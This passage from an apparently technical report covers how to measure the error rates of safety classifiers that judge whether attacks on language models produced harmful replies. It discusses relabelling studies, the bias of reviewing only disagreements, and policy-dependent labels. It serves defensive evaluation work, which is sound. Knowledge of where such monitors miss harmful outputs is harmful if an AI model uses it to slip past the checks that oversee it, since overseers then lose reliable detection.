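Reviews of real disagreements suggest that the correction can be large. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator that classifies whether an attack made a model give a harmful response. Its verdicts differed from the human labels in 84 cases, which reviewers relabelled without seeing the verdict or the original label. They overturned 16 of the 74 apparent misses and 2 of the 10 apparent false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a bigger change for its 0.8-billion-parameter guard model. After its developers corrected the labels, the FNR fell from 9.5% to 3.1%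 and the FPR from 4.3% to 3.2%. They judged that only 3% of the false alarms were labelling errors, so most of the model's excessive flagging was real.

Reviewing only the cases where a classifier's verdict disagrees with the label makes the classifier look better than it is. Reviewers may find that some apparent errors were correct verdicts, but they never see the attacks that both the classifier and the original annotator called safe. The *AI Security Leaderboard* review has this flaw, and the HaloGuard review may too. HaloGuard's developers also have an interest in the outcome. A fairer review mixes the disagreements with a random sample of cases where label and verdict agree, and hides the labels and verdicts from the reviewers.

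The correct label for some inputs depends on the policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined disagreements with the labels in WildGuard's test data and concluded that many arose because the dataset defines harm differently from the policy that the auditors applied, rather than from annotation mistakes. People following the same guidelines also disagree. For *BingoGuard* (2025), several annotators rated the severity of AI replies, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An operator who borrows a public test set should therefore have it double-labelled under the product's own policy, like the examples in the prompt, before calculating any bound. The operator should also count the cases on which the two labellers still disagree. If these make up 2% of the safe inputs, the test cannot support a claim about an FPR of 0.1%.
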